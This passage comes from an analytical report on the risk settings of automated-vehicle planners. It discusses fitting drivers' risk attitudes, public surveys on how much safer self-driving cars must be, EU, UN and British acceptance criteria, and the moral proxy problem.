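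1. The researcher supplies the recorded situations and actions, a model of how the vehicle moves, a list of events that might happen next, and the cost of each result.
2. The program starts with every possible distribution over those events.
3. For each recorded action, it calculates the highest average cost that the driver could have expected if the action really was the best available. It removes all distributions under which the action would have cost more.
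4. The remaining set is the output. It predicts what the driver would do in new situations.

In a simulated example with three possible events, the set was close to the true set after about 20 recorded actions. Because real drivers plan several moves ahead and make mistakes, Singh and colleagues use a different method for them, choosing the set and the cost weights that make the recorded driving most probable. This method lacks the mathematical guarantees of the simpler one.

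Ten people then drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They had to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the leading car held its course, accelerated or braked, each with a probability of 0.3, or changed lanes, with a probability of 0.1. The participants knew the four manoeuvres but not the probabilities. The researchers fitted their model to one minute of each person's driving and tested it on another minute, alongside a standard model that assumes people minimise average cost.

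The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance between the cars better for all ten drivers, with errors 2.6 to 22% lower (about 11% on average). The improvement was largest for a driver who stayed about six car lengths back and smallest for one who stayed about three lengths back, whom the model classed as risk-neutral.

The fitted set for the most cautious driver gives braking a probability of about 0.5 to 0.85, although the true probability was 0.3. In CVaR, α only limits how far the planner may exaggerate the true probabilities, so the set always includes them. The fitted set excludes them, so no value of α describes this driver. The driver seems to have believed that the leader braked more often than it did. A car that copied the set would copy this mistaken belief along with the driver's attitude to risk.

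Another driver's set gave a very low probability to the leading car braking and allowed a wide range of probabilities for it accelerating. Singh and colleagues say that this uncertainty made the driver brake in advance. Their explanation is hard to follow, because a leading car that accelerates is no danger to the car behind, so the set may predict the driver's braking without explaining it.

### Several explanations for the same caution

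The three choices on the slip road narrowed α only because the cost of a collision, K, was known to be 100. A driver who minimises average cost and assigns 300 to a collision would make the same choices, because merging then has an average cost of 3, 1.5 and 2.4 in the three cases, against 2 for waiting. As long as a collision is less likely than α, the CVaR of merging is the collision probability multiplied by K/α, so the researcher can learn only the ratio K/α from these choices. However many such choices the researcher records, an α of 1/3 with K = 100 fits them as well as an α of 1 with K = 300.

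The researcher can tell the two drivers apart only in a situation where a collision is more likely than α. If the probability is 0.5, the driver with α = 1/3 puts the cost of merging at 100, because the worst third of outcomes is all collisions. The risk-neutral driver puts it at 150. If waiting cost 120, the first driver would merge and the second would wait. Researchers can't run this test on a real road, because it would expose drivers to an even chance of a crash.

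*Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) also finds that demonstrations in a single environment only partly determine a person's attitude to risk, and describes earlier work that designs further environments to narrow the possibilities. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which fits models of risk attitude to a grid world and to ride-sharing passengers, warns that some of the options researchers want to test may be so risky that people refuse to take part. A simulator avoids this problem, but a simulated crash doesn't hurt anyone, so people may drive less carefully than they would on a road.

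When the costs are unknown, Singh and colleagues estimate them together with the risk measure. This worked well in a simulated example with 200 recorded actions. The evidence that it separates costs from the risk measure is less convincing for the human drivers. They argue that adjusting the costs alone could not have produced the improvement for the most cautious driver, because that driver's cost weights are "extremely similar" in the risk-sensitive and standard models. Three of the four weights they list are similar, but the weight for coming within collision distance of the leader is 0.092 in the risk-sensitive model and 0.047 in the standard one. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the higher cost placed on near-collisions.

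Habit can also look like caution. A driver who stays behind a lorry for ten miles might be risk-averse or just used to it. Gagne and Dayan fitted α to the choices of 792 people in a laboratory game whose chances of reward drifted over 200 rounds. Letting α vary gave a better model for 40% of them, many with an α below 0.2. In a model without α, slow learning or a tendency to repeat the last choice accounted for the same behaviour. Gagne and Dayan also simulated players with known values of α and estimated α from the simulated choices. The rank correlation between true and estimated values was 0.71, which is high enough to sort people roughly by caution but too low to give any one person's α precisely.

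If a developer only wants the car to merge when a certain driver would, the ratio of K and α is enough. Their separate values matter when the car meets situations unlike the recorded ones, or when someone wants to report α as a measure of how cautious people are.

### Asking people how safe is safe enough

The best-known survey result is that people want self-driving vehicles to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. It comes from *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019), which surveyed 499 people. They were a convenience sample of residents of Tianjin, China, according to a Society for Risk Analysis press release, *Self-driving Cars Must Reduce Traffic Fatalities by at least 75%* (2018).

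The researchers calculated the "four to five times" figure from respondents' ratings, and no respondent stated it directly. Each respondent rated a series of death rates, from one death a year per 1,000 people down to one per 10 million, as never acceptable, hard to accept, easy to accept or fully acceptable. About half rated these for human-driven vehicles and the rest for self-driving ones. The researchers fitted a curve to each group's answers and compared the death rates that equal shares of the two groups accepted. For example, half of those rating human-driven vehicles accepted one death a year per 480,000 people, and half of those rating self-driving vehicles accepted one per 2 million, a ratio of 4.2.

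In an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, the researchers called this single survey "not conclusive" and hoped to repeat it elsewhere. Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated it with 549 people in South Korea in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, and also analysed answers about injuries and property damage. The table shows how many times safer than human-driven vehicles the respondents implicitly wanted self-driving vehicles to be.

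| Harm | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage only | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Death | 4.7 | 5.5 |

Liu and colleagues describe these figures as convergent, though the lowest is less than half the highest. The results for China were similar when the questions expressed risk per kilometre travelled instead of per person.

The absolute levels of risk that respondents called acceptable are much harder to believe than the ratios between them. China's actual rate of road deaths was about 90 times the rate that half of the Chinese respondents would accept from human drivers, and South Korea's was more than eight times the corresponding Korean rate, yet people in both countries use the roads every day. Liu and colleagues explain that people tolerate more risk than they call acceptable because they need to travel. That seems right, but it undermines the other figure from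 the Tianjin survey, that self-driving vehicles should ideally be about a hundred times safer than current traffic, because that figure compares a stated level with an actual one. The ratio of four or five compares two stated levels, so if respondents were equally strict about both kinds of vehicle, the strictness cancels out.

To check the ratio, Liu and colleagues asked 120 South Koreans to imagine a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. They rated the acceptability of its risk at 4.61 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.62 for a human-driven taxi of average safety in an earlier study. A factor of five may therefore be enough to close the gap, but the study didn't test whether a factor of two or three would be enough too. The gap was small to begin with, since a self-driving taxi of average safety had scored 4.01.

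### Why people ask more of machines

Liu and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap in two studies of students, 292 in China and 273 in South Korea. Each student imagined a ride with either a human driver or a self-driving car, both of average safety. Students feared the self-driving car more and trusted it less. Statistically, the lower trust accounted for their lower acceptance of risk. Fear did not, but it helped explain why the Korean students were less willing to ride.

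The ratio people ask for may partly reflect distrust. A respondent who doubts that the car is as safe as the questionnaire states may demand a factor of five in the hope of getting a factor of two. The extra margin allows for error in the safety claim, so a developer who adopts the factor of five and then lowers α for model error may be allowing for the same doubt twice.

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) attribute people's high safety demands for self-driving cars partly to confidence in their own driving. They asked half of 1,745 Americans how much safer than the average driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it, and asked the other half the same about a human ride-sharing driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average. When asked what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as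 they did, respondents gave a median answer of 66%. Respondents were much less likely to accept a self-driving car of a given safety level if they thought they drove more safely than it did.

In that survey, people were significantly more willing to accept a human driver than an equally safe machine only at the higher levels of safety, 75 and 90% better than average. Among respondents who rated themselves below the 90% level, the odds of accepting a human driver at that level were about 2.2 times the odds of accepting a machine. In a second survey, Shariff and colleagues expressed safety as a percentile instead (safer than 90% of drivers), and the odds ratio was about 5.5. The wording affected the size of the difference, but it may not explain the whole change because the respondents were different people. A developer who wanted to know how much extra safety a machine needs would still get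 different answers from the two surveys.

These demands may also change with experience. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents had never been able to try a self-driving vehicle. People who now see driverless taxis every day in their cities might demand either more safety or less.

### Preferences after discussion

Deliberative research gives participants information and time to discuss it before collecting their opinions, whereas a questionnaire collects the opinions people already have. Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues used this method for the British government to explore whether automated vehicles should match "careful and competent" human drivers, the benchmark in British law. The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* (2026) summarises the results of six workshops in three places.

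Support for the benchmark was moderate, and it grew when participants learned that it is stricter than the average driver. Many found its wording ambiguous. They tended to describe good driving by behaviour and seldom by statistics or outcomes. One suggestion, which others liked, was to use the advanced driving test. This is practical because a developer can record drivers who have passed such a test and fit a model to them, which would remove many errors that ordinary drivers make and nobody endorses. An experimenter could remove others by telling participants the true probabilities, which Singh and colleagues withheld.

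A separate survey by the consultancy DG Cities shows how much information can matter. Its report *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* says that 92% of respondents underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023, and that the average guess was less than half the official figure. The consultation paper adds that many respondents did not see safety as a priority, but that making automated vehicles safer than careful and competent drivers could considerably increase support. Messages about the vehicles' safety features also persuaded people more than messages about human error.

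People might answer differently if they considered the lives that could be lost by waiting for safer cars. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate by Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that introducing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are nearly perfect. Neither Shariff and colleagues' questions nor those in the Tianjin survey mentioned this trade-off. Liu and colleagues object that early crashes could turn people against the technology, which would reduce the number of lives saved. People would need to weigh both possibilities to form a considered preference.

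### From a preference to a number in the planner

The answer also depends on whose preferences are measured. Shariff and colleagues asked people about riding in a car, as did Liu and colleagues in their taxi studies, so both measured passengers' preferences. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people wanted others to buy cars that would sacrifice their passengers for the greater good, but preferred to ride in cars that protect passengers no matter what. This is less of a problem for the Tianjin survey, which asked about deaths in the whole population, including pedestrians, whereas the simulator experiment included no bystanders.

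Even if everyone agreed on a factor of five, it would not determine α. Suppose the merging car meets 1,000 gaps, and merging has a collision probability of 0.0001 in 900 of them and 0.005 in the other 100. With the usual costs, a car with α = 0.5 merges into every gap and has 0.59 collisions on average. A car with α = 0.1 refuses the 100 riskier gaps and has 0.09, so it is 6.6 times as safe. Any other α between 0.005 and 0.25 gives the same result, because the car accepts and refuses the same gaps. No value of α makes the car exactly five times as safe, and a different mix of gaps would change these results. The developer could also reach the target by fitting better brakes or sensors, without changing α.

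The factor of five is therefore better suited to an acceptance criterion for the whole vehicle, and the developer would still have to derive a setting from that criterion.

Preferences could be more useful for choosing among the results of a sweep. The developer could show people the collisions and delays at each setting, or videos of the car merging, and ask which they would accept as a passenger, as the driver behind or as a pedestrian. None of these surveys included that question. The developer could use the answers to choose a setting without anyone having to understand α. The choice would apply only to that version of the software and the traffic in the simulator, so the developer would have to repeat the sweep and the survey after a major update.

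## How much risk laws and standards accept

Lawmakers and standards bodies use several kinds of acceptance criteria. Some set a maximum rate of harm, and some compare the machine with the service it replaces or with a good driver. British safety law requires operators to keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost far more than it is worth. These criteria are more common than a rule that the whole vehicle must be, for example, five times as safe as a human driver. The choice matters because the same vehicle can meet one criterion but not another.

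### Five criteria and one taxi service

Suppose a driverless taxi service causes 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of driving. Human-driven taxis in the same district cause 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, and the careful, sober drivers among them cause 0.6 × 10⁻⁷. A better sensor would cost £1,000 per car and halve the service's rate.

| Criterion | What it requires | Where it is found | Taxi service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical rate | Harm below a stated rate, here 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour | Aviation rules; an example in EU vehicle law | Passes |
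| GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good") | A new system at least as safe overall as the existing one | French railways | Passes |
| Positive risk balance | Less harm overall than the human driving it replaces | Report of the German government's ethics commission (2017) | Passes |
| ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") | Every precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit | British health and safety law | Fails |
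| Competent and careful human driver | At least the safety of a good driver | UN rules; British draft principles | Fails |

GAMAB and positive risk balance are nearly the same test. They differ if the service causes exactly 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the same rate as human driving, which satisfies GAMAB but not positive risk balance. Both tests allow one danger to grow if another shrinks by more.

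Without the sensor, the taxi service fails ALARP. A taxi that drives 3,000 hours a year for five years causes 0.00135 deaths on average, and the sensor would prevent half of them. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the sensor is worth £1,350 per car, which is more than it costs. The operator therefore has to fit it, even though the service already meets the numerical rate. British regulators also set an upper limit, above which they treat a risk as intolerable even if reducing it is expensive. For members of the public, the Health and Safety Executive has suggested a limit of one death per 10,000 people a year.

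Of the five criteria, ALARP is the easiest to apply to a range of risk settings. In the merging simulation by Tang and colleagues, an operator under ALARP could hardly defend α = 1.0, since the car at α = 0.6 had no collisions in the training traffic and completed more merges. ALARP would probably not require α = 0.02, which was no safer than 0.6 in the training traffic and almost stopped the car from merging in other traffic. Any setting that brought the whole vehicle to the required safety level would meet the other four criteria.

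### Rates for aircraft, trains and drones

The best-known numerical limit applies to large aeroplanes. It covers catastrophic failure conditions, which would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. EU and US certification guidance for rule 25.1309 calls for each such condition to have an average probability of the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. The rule also forbids designs in which a single failure could cause such a condition.

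The guidance bases the number on past accident rates. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. New designs should do no worse, so all systems together are allowed one catastrophic failure in 10 million hours. The guidance then arbitrarily assumes that an aeroplane has about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions and divides the allowed risk equally among them. A planner's δ comes from the same top-down division, except that the risk is divided among 36,000 decisions an hour instead of 100 failure conditions.

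The 10⁻⁹ figure therefore applies to a single failure condition, and it is a rate of accidents, not deaths. If a jet carrying 150 people had accidents at the full 10⁻⁷ rate and everyone on board died each time, it would cause 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ deaths per flight hour. That is 150 times the EU's indicative figure for a driverless vehicle, although people often cite aviation as the stricter example.

EU railway rules use a similar scale for failures of technical systems that could lead directly to an accident. The limit is 10⁻⁹ per operating hour if the accident would typically kill many people, and 10⁻⁷ if it would affect only a few and kill at least one.

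For drones, the target covers people on the ground, so the reliability it requires depends on how many people are below. The Specific Operations Risk Assessment, a method that EU authorities use for flights too risky for the basic rules, has a target level of safety of one death on the ground per million flight hours. Suppose a falling drone kills anyone within an area of 10 square metres. Over a suburb with 1,000 people per square kilometre, each crash kills 0.01 people on average, so the drone may crash once in 10,000 hours. Over farmland with one person per square kilometre, it could crash every ten hours and still meet the target. Operators needn't do this arithmetic, because the actual method sorts flights into classes.

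The aircraft and railway limits apply to equipment failures. But a car can merge with a 1% chance of collision and hit somebody even though every part worked as designed. Rules for driverless vehicles have to cover such collisions too.

### The EU's 10⁻⁷

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the EU's approval procedure for fully automated vehicles and requires them to be free of unreasonable risk. It defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. This is close to GAMAB. The manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria and must take into account, "where available", accident data, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the art.

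The figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation appears only in a footnote, as an indicative criterion based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. Manufacturers may use other metrics and methods if they can demonstrate that there is no unreasonable risk.

*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (edited by Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), a non-binding document from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls the footnote "merely one example". Under this interpretation, the manufacturer may choose any metric, qualitative or quantitative, and also chooses the comparable service, such as taxis for a robotaxi or lorries for driverless freight between depots. If no data exist for a truly comparable service, the manufacturer can propose expert judgement instead of using data for a different one.

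The choice of metric can change how strict the criterion is. Ciuffo and colleagues accept deaths per kilometre or per trip as alternatives to deaths per hour. A limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour allows 5 deaths per billion kilometres for a shuttle that averages 20 km/h, but only 1.25 for a lorry that averages 80 km/h. The hourly figure is therefore more lenient for slow vehicles than a figure per kilometre set for general traffic. Counting only deaths also favours slow vehicles, which may injure people often but seldom kill them. The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for road safety, asked for the minimum level to cover serious injuries as well. The regulation's definition of unreasonable risk doesn't mention serious injuries separately.

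The definition, which compares the vehicle with manual driving in general, is also in some tension with the duty to consider competent and careful drivers. Ciuffo and colleagues point out that aggregate accident data don't separate such drivers from the rest, and that the drivers in fatal accidents are especially unrepresentative of them. They suggest manufacturers could compensate with a more ambitious threshold. Suppose careful drivers account for 90% of driving hours but only half of the deaths. If the average rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, theirs is about 5.6 × 10⁻⁸. A vehicle that just meets the footnote's figure is then almost twice as dangerous as a careful driver, but its risk could still be reasonable under the regulation's definition.

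Ciuffo and colleagues add that manufacturers may take into account the public's low tolerance of crashes by automated vehicles, and that tightening the criteria over time may be good practice. ETSC had wanted the law itself to include a commitment to review the minimum levels periodically, but the articles and performance requirements contain none.

It would take years of driving on public roads to test whether vehicles meet the figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. Under the EU's small-series scheme, manufacturers can register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type per year. If 1,500 vehicles each drove ten hours a day, they would drive about 5.5 million hours in a year. At exactly 10⁻⁷, they would cause about one death every two years, so a year without a death would be very little evidence that they meet the figure.

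### The 2026 amendment on parking

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026, mainly for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. It prepares for sales of self-parking cars in unlimited numbers and adds technical requirements for them. It did not change the definition of unreasonable risk, the manufacturer's duty to define acceptance criteria or the footnote.

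Under these requirements, the system must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or lie in its path in the direction of driving. The requirements are not expressed as a rate. The manufacturer specifies the safety distance, the maximum speed (30 km/h at most) and the smallest road user that the system can detect, while the approval authority sets the criteria for passing a test.

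The ban on collisions, if taken literally, is a chance constraint with δ = 0, which would keep a car on an ordinary road from moving. It is more workable in a car park, where the car can go slowly. If a child could step out 1 metre ahead, a car that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² can stop in time only below about 9 km/h. The manufacturer has to reduce the speed wherever somebody could be hidden that close, and delay matters little in a car park. The same approach on a city street would mean driving past every parked van at 9 km/h.

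### The UN's competent and careful driver

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body that writes vehicle rules, adopted two sets of rules on automated driving at its session of 22 to 26 June 2026. One, UN Regulation 185, belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The other, Global Technical Regulation 26, belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States and China, and countries have to write it into their own law before it binds anyone.

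A group under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) produced both. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), the central principle is that automated driving systems must pose no unreasonable risk and must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. This standard is stricter than one based on the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted driving.

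The rules set no single number for this level. A co-chair of the drafting group explains in the session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system throughout the product's life, as UN News (2026) reports, and must show that their simulators and other test environments are credible. China told the group that its own regulation builds on the global draft but is more detailed.

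Regulation 185 isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement of the draft on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, the regulation will then count as adopted and enter into force, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

Guidance on how to apply the comparator is still in preparation. In May 2026 the British government proposed that manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the level of a competent and careful driver. A later revision, summarised in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, keeps that idea and calls the comparator a "general concept". Manufacturers may compare their system with a reference driver, assess its behaviour, or combine several approaches, none of which is presumed to be better. They must allow for national differences and select and process any data on human drivers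 appropriately.

How much freedom this gives manufacturers depends on what explanations authorities accept. Suppose two manufacturers each model a competent driver travelling at 50 km/h who brakes at 7 m/s² when a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead. The first manufacturer's driver reacts in 0.75 seconds and stops after about 24 metres. The second's reacts in 1.5 seconds and hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h. An automated car that hit the pedestrian at 25 km/h would do worse than the first driver but better than the second. Both manufacturers could cite research on reaction times to support their claim to have modelled a competent and careful driver.

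A behaviour-based approach avoids choosing a reaction time, but someone has to decide which behaviours count. The Department for Transport reports that the Dutch vehicle authority is considering one way to do this for automated lane-keeping systems. The Dutch approach is much more specific than the UN text because it defines the careful and competent driver as one proficient enough to start training as a driving examiner, and compares the system's driving with several categories drawn from human driving standards.

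The flexibility is understandable, since countries have different roads and there is no agreed statistical description of a good driver. But countries under the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, so one authority's lenient reading could affect road safety in other countries. Detailed common guidance would reduce that danger. The World Forum is expected to consider the guidance document in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). Regulation 185 could therefore apply for about two months before its guidance is final, and even the final guidance will create no new obligations.

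### Why Britain declined a number

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, which ministers will use when deciding whether a vehicle may drive itself. The statement must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer with the vehicles than without them. In June 2026, the Department for Transport proposed a draft that sets the standard at the level of careful and competent drivers and no higher.

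Opinions had differed for years. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had put forward three standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver;
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault;
- safer overall than the average human driver.

Everyone who responded agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about which standard to adopt. When an earlier government proposed the competent and careful standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some opponents thought it was too low for machines that never get tired.

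The Department for Transport now argues that nobody has defined a measurable standard above careful and competent driving. When respondents were asked to describe driving above that level, they listed many of the behaviours that others had listed for the level itself. The Department also expects that a standard above the UN's would delay the introduction of self-driving vehicles that could save lives. One respondent warned that human drivers might become more aggressive around cars that were too cautious.

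Some people had suggested a numerical standard, such as having a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers or performing as well as the safest few per cent of them. The Department rejected this for several reasons.

| The Department's reason | Strength |
|---|---|
| British trials and pilots will be too small to give statistically significant results in the short to medium term | Strong for deaths, weaker for minor collisions, which are more frequent |
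| A fair benchmark is hard to set, because safety varies between types of road, local data are thin and some police forces have had recording problems | Real, but the government needs a benchmark anyway for its yearly monitoring |
| Collision statistics arrive too late for the decision to authorise a vehicle | Strong for road data; simulation can supply estimates earlier, if it is credible |

The Department's evidence illustrates the first reason. It cites research by Waymo, a US driverless taxi company, which reports 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles without anyone at the wheel. At an average of 20 miles per hour, that distance takes about 2.8 million hours. A fleet that exactly met the EU's figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would cause 0.28 deaths in that time, so the distance is far too short to test a death rate, although it was long enough for Waymo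 to report a difference in injuries. A numerical target for injuries might therefore become practical once British fleets are large enough, but a target for deaths would need much more driving.

Refusing to set a number also postpones the need for a benchmark until after the vehicles are on the road. Ministers must report every year on whether automated vehicles meet the two aims in the Act, and they can't judge whether roads are safer without estimating what would have happened otherwise.

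The draft replaces the number with ten principles about behaviour. Among other things, a self-driving vehicle should obey traffic law, respond to hazards, adapt to the weather, behave predictably and interact safely with emergency services. The Department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles together will be as safe as such drivers. That may be true, but the Department itself warns that automated vehicles differ from humans and may introduce different risks. For example, a car could behave well throughout its assessment and later fail to recognise a person on a kind of scooter that was not on the test route.

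One British principle goes further than the EU's definition, which compares overall risk, by calling for no disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. Suppose human-driven taxis kill 6 passengers and 4 pedestrians, and driverless ones kill 1 passenger and 7 pedestrians over the same distance. Total deaths fall from 10 to 8, which satisfies the EU definition, but the British principle would count against the driverless taxis.

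The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the Department has promised to publish a summary of the responses and the government's reply. The Act already names the careful and competent standard as the minimum aim, but the standard remains a proposal for the British principles until ministers issue a final statement.

### The United States and general standards

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, so no federal authority has to accept a level of risk before a vehicle goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety, usually after problems have appeared on the road. The UN rules could change this, but they don't have to. In its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), NHTSA asked for public comments on the draft global regulation to inform the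 government's position, including how that position might relate to future domestic action.

Several voluntary standards tell companies how to build or organise a safety argument, and leave the level to them.

| Text | What it covers | Treatment of acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Dangers in road vehicles that arise without a fault, such as a missed pedestrian | The developer defines acceptance criteria and validation targets; GAMAB, ALARP and positive risk balance are among the possible bases |
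| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | The developer argues that the risk is acceptable; no fixed pass mark for performance |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Design, verification and validation of automated driving systems | The developer sets and justifies criteria |
| AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | AI systems of all kinds | The framework explicitly prescribes no risk tolerance |

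ISO 21448 applies most closely to the slip-road problem because it covers behaviour that is dangerous even though nothing has failed, such as a planner accepting too small a gap. It requires the developer to show that such behaviour doesn't push the residual risk above the chosen criterion. The standard helps developers find dangers that a list of component faults would omit, but they need another source for the criterion's value.

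The EU's AI Act has a broad rule of the same type. Article 9(5) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures that leave an acceptable residual risk for each hazard and overall. It doesn't specify a rate or a method of calculating one. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

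Article 9(5) doesn't apply directly to cars, aircraft or trains, which have their own EU approval laws. But the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future rules under those laws. The rules for road vehicles could eventually require a separate judgement on each hazard. The current definition of unreasonable risk covers only the overall level, so an increase in the risk from one hazard can be offset by reductions in others.

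### Whether any text governs the planner's setting

None of the provisions in the next table contains a tail fraction α, a violation probability δ, a risk-aversion coefficient θ or a named risk measure such as CVaR. The table lists the part of each provision that is closest to a planner setting. For the UN rules, it covers UNECE's published summaries of Regulation 185 and its draft guidance.

| Provisions | Nearest thing to a planner setting | Who fixes it |
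|---|---|---|
| EU regulation of 2022: articles, information form and performance requirements | Limits on acceleration with standing or unrestrained passengers (2.4 m/s²) and, as a target, on braking in a controlled stop (4 m/s²) | The Commission |
| EU amendment of 2026: performance requirements for valet parking | Safety distance and matching maximum speed | The manufacturer, up to 30 km/h |
| Joint Research Centre guidance on acceptance criteria | Threshold for the whole vehicle's residual risk | The manufacturer |
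| UNECE summaries | Level of a competent and careful driver | The manufacturer, with an explanation |
| British draft: ten principles | "Safe margins" in different road and weather conditions | Nobody; the draft has no figure |

Of these, the valet-parking rule comes closest to regulating how cautious a planner must be, because its safety distance directly changes what the car does. But a planner could keep that distance and still use any α for its other decisions.

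The European Commission's 2022 regulation restricts the cost table. If the system can't avoid endangering human life, it may not weigh people by their personal characteristics or put the protection of people inside the vehicle above that of people outside. It should also take the vulnerability of road users into account. A developer who assigned a cost of 100 to a passenger's death and 50 to a pedestrian's would therefore have a legal problem. Correcting the costs would solve it whether the risk setting α was 1 or 0.05.

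The same regulation requires the system to adapt to safety risks and give "the highest priority to the protection of human life". It also requires the vehicle to adapt to surrounding traffic, for instance by not disrupting its flow, and allows as much overall risk as comparable manual driving. The priority therefore can't require the merging car to wait whenever the collision probability is above zero, as a literal reading would, and it doesn't determine α.

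Lawmakers have a good reason to leave α out of the law, because the same α can produce different behaviour in two vehicles with different cost functions, predictions or planning rules. A uniform legal minimum would therefore not make them equally safe. Authorities could still require manufacturers to declare the setting and its definition. British respondents came close to this when they suggested "transparent and risk-based decision taking" as a behaviour specific to automated vehicles. The Department for Transport drew up principles for two other such behaviours but not for this one, and it left explainability to other parts of the regulatory system.

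The EU information form, which manufacturers submit with an application for approval, has entries for acceptance criteria, test results and the uncertainty of those results. It has no specific entry for the risk setting, though a manufacturer could include it in the required description of basic performance, which covers planning. Two manufacturers could both enter 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour as their criterion while one used α = 0.6 on the slip road and the other used α = 0.4, and the authority would have to ask to find out. After a collision, the setting is a little easier to trace because the vehicle must record which software version was running. An investigator could then get the setting from the manufacturer, if the manufacturer had kept a record of it for each version.

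## Who should set the level, and whose risk it should cover

Laws and standards don't specify α, δ and θ, so the developer sets them by default. The developer knows best how each setting affects the system, but its customers want to arrive quickly, and the person injured in a collision may not be one of them. Four other parties have some claim to choose or at least limit the level.

| Who sets the level | Best argument for | Best argument against |
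|---|---|---|
| Designer | Knows how the setting interacts with the costs and predictions, and can test it | Gains from faster trips and doesn't bear the injuries |
| Operator, such as a taxi company | Sees incidents daily and knows the local roads | Has the same commercial motive, and two operators could expose one street to different risks |
| User | Rides in the car and may care a great deal about danger | Can't judge α, and other people bear much of the risk |
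| Regulator | Can protect people outside the car and treat all manufacturers alike | Knows less about each planner, and the same α produces different behaviour in different vehicles |
| Public body, such as a citizens' assembly | Can include people who walk and cycle | Works slowly, and its majority may accept risks that fall on a minority |

Even if all five were honest and well informed, they might want different levels, because a user is responsible for one car and a regulator for thousands.

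### The moral proxy problem

Driverless cars make morally serious choices but can't bear responsibility for them. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, therefore treats such machines as proxies for a human. That human could be a "low-level agent", who would have faced the choice if the machine didn't exist, such as the driver, or a "high-level agent", who controls the choices of many machines at once, such as a designer or a regulator. She calls the question of which agent the machine represents the "moral proxy problem", and argues that the answer changes how the machine should treat risk.

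In Thoma's main driving example, a car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside while another car, with two people in it, comes up from behind in the next lane. Staying in lane has a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian. Changing lanes has a 0.1% chance of killing both people in the other car. The first car's passenger is safe either way. Staying causes 0.003 deaths on average and changing causes 0.002, so a car that minimises average deaths changes lanes. Thoma expects that many people, even after reflection, would stay in lane to rule out killing two, and she finds this neither irrational nor immoral.

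Suppose a designer must make 100,000 such choices at once, all in the same way. Always staying in the lane kills 300 people on average, and always changing lanes kills 200. If the cases are independent, the chance that changing lanes kills more people in total than staying is about one in 10,000. A designer who still chose to stay would be accepting about 100 extra deaths on average to avoid an unusually high death toll that will almost certainly not occur.

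The same reversal happens in her example of a rescue centre, which can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. In a single emergency, choosing the certain rescue seems reasonable. Over 100 emergencies, that choice saves 100 people, while taking the gamble each time saves 150 on average and has a less than 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

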